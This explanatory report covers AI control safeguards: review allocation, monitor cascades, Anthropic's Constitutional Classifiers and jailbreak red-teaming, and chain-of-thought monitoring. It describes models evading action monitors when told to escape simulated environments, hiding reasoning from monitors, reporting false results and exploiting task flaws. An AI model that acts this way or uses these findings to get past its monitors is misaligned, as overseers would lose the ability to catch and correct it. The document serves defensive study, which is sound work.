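AI control is the study of safeguards that should still work if a model deliberately works against its overseers. The developer relies on ordinary software, human reviewers and sometimes a weaker model that they have better reason to trust, rather than assuming that the model means well. These safeguards may still protect against harm if the model's record of good behaviour is misleading.

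Human review is scarce, so developers need to choose what to review. Suppose an agent makes 900 code edits and 100 software releases a day. A harmful edit does 1 unit of damage and a harmful release does 10, and people can review 100 of these actions before they take effect. If the reviewers choose actions at random, a harmful release has a 90% chance of getting through, so its expected damage is 9. If they instead review a random 90 releases and 10 edits, the expected damage from any one harmful action is at most 1.

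How often each kind of action has caused harm is a poor guide to what a misaligned agent will do. If every harmful action so far has been an edit, concentrating on edits makes sense against accidental mistakes, but an agent that works against its overseers can choose a release instead. The developer should consider how much damage each kind of action could do, even if that kind has never caused harm.

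The edits still need some review because small harms can add up. If a tenth of the edits are harmful, reviewers who check 10 at random each day will find at least one harmful edit on about 65% of days. All of these figures depend on reviewers recognizing harm when they see it.

These safeguards make a well-behaved model less useful. If each review takes 10 minutes, 100 reviews a day take nearly 17 hours of staff time, and the work has to wait for approval. Developers measure the protection by counting how much harm gets past the safeguards when people or other models act as a misaligned agent. As with calibration on red-team attacks, they have to repeat the test as models become more capable.

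### When human and AI values differ slightly

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a milder problem, in which an AI agent and a human have similar but not identical values. At each decision, the agent either acts alone or asks the human, while the human either trusts the agent or oversees it. The human can change or stop an action only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

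Suppose the human and the agent place values on any way of playing the game that differ by at most δ. Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent gains more than 2δ by acting alone at one decision instead of asking, the human gains too. For example, suppose δ is 5 and acting alone raises the value to the agent from 100 to 112. The value to the human is then at least 107 if the agent acts alone and at most 105 if it asks. If the agent gains only 8, the human could lose up to 2.

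A related result covers rewards that have a shared part and a private part of at most κ per step. If acting alone benefits the agent, it reduces the human's total value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where each step counts γ times as much as the one before. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the reduction is at most 4, while total value can reach about 100 if the shared reward can be as high as 1 per step, so a small difference in values does limited damage.

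These guarantees are local, since they compare two choices at one decision while all other behaviour stays the same. They also become useless when values differ greatly, because δ is then as large as the stakes. The agent can always avoid oversight by not asking, so the game doesn't replace enforced limits on a model that may be hostile.

Overman and Bayati tested cooperation by training two language models, one as the agent and one as the human overseer, on simulated office and household tasks. Both models received the same reward, which penalized violations and needless oversight. The agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, while the overseer stepped in at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. The models therefore added little needless oversight in this test, but the training rewards depended on risk labels that a developer would have to supply, and no real people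 took part.

### Where the comparison with a car fails

A car can usually brake, but stopping isn't always safe. Bansal and colleagues assume that obstacles stand still, so their guarantee doesn't cover oncoming traffic. Stopping a software agent halfway through a task can also do harm. If an agent is moving customer records to a new database, stopping it might leave some records in neither place.

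The Simplex rule still applies if the developer can define a recoverable state. For example, when an agent moves records, a gate could let it delete an old record only after a trusted program has verified the new copy, so that someone could finish or reverse the move from any point. Nobody can take back a sent email, so the framework could delay outgoing messages by an hour to give a person time to cancel them.

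Simplex also needs a measure of how close the system is to danger and a limit on how far it can move between checks. The delivery robot moves at most 5 centimetres between checks. A software agent has no such limit unless the developer enforces one at the interface. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. The models would help build an explicit description of objects, positions and constraints that other software could check, but would not control the machine directly. Zheng and colleagues warn that errors in perception carry over into this description. For office work, someone would first have to decide what such a description should contain.

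Harm may also be impossible to detect from any single action. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier safety checks for vehicles mostly concern immediate dangers such as collisions. Its framework instead checks whether the vehicle could still complete its whole mission after a command, including reaching its checkpoints, avoiding restricted areas and staying within its remaining budget. A gate for an office agent can similarly track total spending or the amount of data sent out.

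Research has few totals like these to track. An agent can report a false result using only permitted actions, and people may not discover the error until other work depends on it. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness from their guarantee because it depends on what the text means. A developer could hold back each result until a trusted team has reproduced it, but if checking a result takes as long as producing it, this fallback uses up nearly all the time the agent was supposed to save.

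## Cheap screening, escalation and layered safeguards

Only a few of an AI system's outputs need an expensive check, but the developer doesn't know in advance which ones. A cascade runs a cheap monitor on every case and escalates only the suspicious ones to a more accurate and more expensive monitor. The cost stays low only if most cases are easy to clear, which is a strong assumption. For protection, the cascade also assumes that the cheap monitor will flag nearly every harmful case as at least slightly suspicious.

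### The cost and the catch

If the first check costs *c₁* per case, the second costs *c₂*, and a share *e* of cases escalates, the average cost per case is

*c₁* + *e* × *c₂*.

Suppose the first check costs a third as much as the second, and 10% of cases escalate. If the second check costs 1 unit, the average cost per case is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, or 57% less than running the second check on everything. The first check accounts for 77% of this average, so halving its cost would save 0.17 units, while halving the escalation rate would save only 0.05 units.

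More cases may escalate during a wave of attacks or after a change in how people use the system. The cascade still costs less than the second check alone as long as fewer than two-thirds of cases escalate, and it never costs more than 1.33 times as much.

The limit on protection is stricter, because a cascade catches nothing that its first stage misses. If the first stage escalates 90% of harmful cases and the second confirms 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. A perfect second stage would raise this only to 90%.

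The developer can make the first stage more sensitive, but it will then escalate more safe cases. The table assumes that nearly all cases are safe and that the first stage's scores for harmful and safe cases are normally distributed, with averages three standard deviations apart.

| Harmful cases the first stage misses | Safe cases it escalates | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.38 |
| 5% | 9% | 0.42 |
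| 1% | 25% | 0.58 |
| 0.1% | 54% | 0.87 |

Lowering the miss rate from 10% to 1% adds 0.21 to the computation, but users won't notice an escalation unless the second stage also flags the case. Used alone at the same threshold, the first stage would block a quarter of all safe cases. The developer can choose the threshold by conformal calibration, and can also send a random 1% of the cleared cases to the second stage to estimate how much the first stage misses. This adds only 0.01 to the computation.

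### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get around a model's safeguards. The main concern is universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field such as chemical or biological weapons. The classifiers are language models trained on synthetic examples. Another model generates these examples from a constitution, which is a written list of permitted and restricted content.

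*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The second scores an answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests.

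The human testing used an earlier prototype that refused far more often. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got it to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. This result is weaker evidence about the later version with low overhead.

The testing also revealed a fault outside the classifiers. A programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Such gaps can last for months. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that it hadn't noticed earlier. A classifier's measured miss rate applies only to traffic that the classifier checks and can block.

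Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built the next generation in three steps, which they tested separately in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its prompt, since an answer can look harmless out of context. This was more robust but used 50% more compute. They then put a classifier about a third the size in front of it, which escalated roughly 10% of traffic, as in the example above. The two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier. A factor of three came from a newer second-stage classifier and a more efficient pipeline, and the remaining factor of 1.8 came from splitting the work into stages.

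Because the first stage now used the most compute, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activity. The model already produces this activity as it writes its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines the probe's and the classifier's scores to decide whether to refuse.

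The table compares the four systems. Costs are relative to the previous generation's safeguards. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

| System | Relative cost | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 |
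| Single classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 |

The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic during a month-long trial. With a first stage that uses almost no compute, the formula for compute gives 0.055 instead of 0.43, matching the eightfold reduction Cunningham and colleagues report. If an attack made every exchange escalate, compute would rise about 18-fold but would still be about 64% of the previous generation's.

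The 3.5% is a share of the computation the old safeguards used, not of the guarded model's computation. If the old safeguards added about 24% to the model's computation, the new ones would add a little under 1%. This conversion is rough because the previous-generation system in the table isn't the exact version that Sharma and colleagues measured.

The savings are much clearer than the gain in robustness. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. If the system were as vulnerable as the previous generation, a result at least this favourable compared with the earlier 13 would still occur about 15% of the time, even treating the attempts as independent. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system or the two-stage cascade, but outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade,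 using automated tools and considerable effort.

The increase in refusals is also small enough to justify guarding against rare harm. If one exchange in a million is seriously harmful, almost all refusals are mistakes. A system that refuses 0.05% of exchanges then wrongly refuses about 500 for each harmful one it might stop. A safeguard that raises the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points adds about 3,800 wrong refusals for each harmful exchange it might stop.

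Progress against jailbreaks has been uneven across companies. The UK government reported that the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold improvement. But the red-teamers still found some way to bypass the safeguards of every system they tested.

### Layers and shared blind spots

A cascade blocks a case only after both stages flag it, while a layered defence blocks a case if either safeguard flags it. The table compares the two, assuming that each monitor misses 10% of harmful cases and flags 5% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent.

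| Arrangement | Harmful cases missed | Safe cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 5% |
| Cascade of two | 19% | 0.25% |
| Two layers | 1% | 9.75% |

As noted at the start, the 1% miss rate holds only if the two monitors' misses are unrelated. In general, if each monitor misses a share *q* and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss

*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*).

| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
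|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate for the weaker monitors and raises it 11-fold for the better ones. The more reliable the layers are, the more their joint miss rate depends on rare causes that make them all fail at once.

For example, suppose 5% of attacks use a style that no monitor of a certain type recognizes, and each monitor independently misses about 5.3% of the other attacks. One monitor then misses 10% of all attacks, two together miss about 5.3%, and three miss about 5.0%. An attacker who discovers the style can use it every time, and the monitors will then miss every attack. The correlation between monitors' misses may therefore be much higher on future attacks than the correlation measured on past ones.

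### Do alignment methods fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven training methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, including very rapid growth in capabilities, collusion between AI systems and deception that emerges early in training.

They conclude that three methods that fit easily into current training share five of these conditions. The methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three adjust a pretrained model using feedback, so all three could fail if the model is already deceptive, or if judging a task is hardly easier than doing it. They also add some of the least overhead of any methods on the list. A developer who adds only low-overhead safeguards may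 therefore end up with several that fail for the same reasons.

Debate and representation engineering, which directly changes a model's internal activity, have more complementary weaknesses. Dung and Mai think debate is vulnerable to collusion but might expose early deception, while representation engineering is vulnerable to early deception but might withstand collusion. The only threat they find to both is that a model may generalize from its safety training in dangerous ways. They recommend more research on combining the two, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

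These are judgements about whether a method could fail under some condition, not measured failure rates, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. Their table and text are inconsistent in places. For example, the table marks iterated amplification, in which people split hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, as prone to neither deception nor collusion, but the text describes it as possibly prone to both. The analysis is useful mainly for identifying which pairs of methods to test together.

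Cunningham and colleagues measured overlap between safeguards by scoring about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges with two classifiers and a probe. The probe's ranking of the exchanges agreed less with the larger classifier's ranking than the smaller classifier's did. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, because the probe relied on different information, and it needed almost no extra compute. Some of the measured advantage may be due to chance, since they chose the weights for each combination on the same exchanges they used to compare the combinations.

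The probe and the classifiers still learned from data generated from the same constitution, so a kind of harm that the constitution omits could get past both. Similar models can also make similar mistakes without any attacker, as in the panel of three AI judges described earlier, which was only about as useful as one and a half independent judges. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier AI agent to monitor another as typical, so shared mistakes are a practical concern. A developer can estimate how often the layers fail together by running them all on the same staged attacks and counting the attacks that every layer misses, instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

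### Monitoring visible reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of harmful intent. This monitoring is an attractive extra layer because the text may reveal a plan before any action looks suspicious. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call it a new but fragile opportunity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, AISI and other organizations.

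They give two reasons why it can work. The stronger one is that models have to write out their reasoning when a task is hard enough. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can return to an early one only as text that the model writes and then reads. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text. The weaker reason is that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't have to. In tests, models that exploited flaws in their tasks often wrote openly that they were doing so.

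A developer who treats a harmless-looking chain of thought as evidence of safety has to assume that serious harm requires long reasoning, and that the relevant part of that reasoning appears in text people can understand. Korbak and colleagues say that neither is guaranteed, since some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and a model might write down only the innocent part.

Several ordinary development choices could also weaken the assumption. Training that rewards only correct final answers does nothing to keep a model's reasoning readable. Training on the reasoning, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, may make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its decision. Training on final answers can also have this effect, because the same network produces both the reasoning and the answers. New designs might let models reason at length in internal numbers, without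 any text.

Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend that developers measure how well monitors can catch each model's misbehaviour, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. A developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if training has made its reasoning less readable, or avoid a design that hides reasoning. The developer then gives up the performance of the better model. Korbak and colleagues do not recommend that developers always preserve readable reasoning, because some training on the reasoning might improve a model's behaviour by more than it weakens the monitor.

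In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight was likely to change. AISI then used its tests of unreleased models to track the properties that monitoring depends on. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

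One of these properties is that models need to write out hard reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use.

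Monitors that read only actions also became less effective. When AISI told models to try to leave a simulated restricted environment, recent models evaded such a monitor more often than earlier ones did in the weakest environment. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions. AISI considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

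A monitor of reasoning and a monitor of actions may both weaken as the model becomes more capable. Suppose each misses 5% of harmful cases from an ordinary model and 50% from a more capable one, and their misses are independent for either model. A developer who thinks the two possibilities equally likely expects each monitor to miss 27.5%. The chance that both miss the same harmful case is 12.6%, higher than the 7.6% found by multiplying the two averages, because both monitors are worse when the model is more capable.

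The developer can guard against uninformative reasoning by letting the reasoning monitor raise alarms but never cancel them. A suspicious chain of thought triggers escalation, but the developer still investigates suspicious actions when the chain of thought looks clean, and still enforces limits on what the agent can do. If the reasoning becomes uninformative, the developer loses an extra source of alarms, but the other layers protect as well as before. In exchange, the developer has to run the monitor and investigate alarms that a clean chain of thought would otherwise have settled.

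### When limited ability provides the protection

A model that can't carry out a covert plan is safe even if its monitors are weak. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples withheld from the public version of Anthropic's report, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

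Anthropic claims less for its safeguards when misalignment is unknown and pervades a model's behaviour. It considers catastrophic harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated" in that case, compared with "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts. It argues separately that severe misalignment of the unknown, pervasive kind is very unlikely.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is misaligned, a 2% chance that it could carry out a dangerous covert plan, and a 50% chance that such a plan would get past the safeguards. If we treat these as independent, the risk of a successful plan is 0.05%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the same safeguards leave a risk of 1.25%. To bring the risk back to 0.05%, the safeguards would have to stop 98% of such plans instead of half. The developer would also need evidence that the safeguards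 can do this against a model that is good at hiding what it does.

Evidence about capabilities is becoming harder to get. METR, which had much greater access to Anthropic's internal data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests in that area have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further gains.
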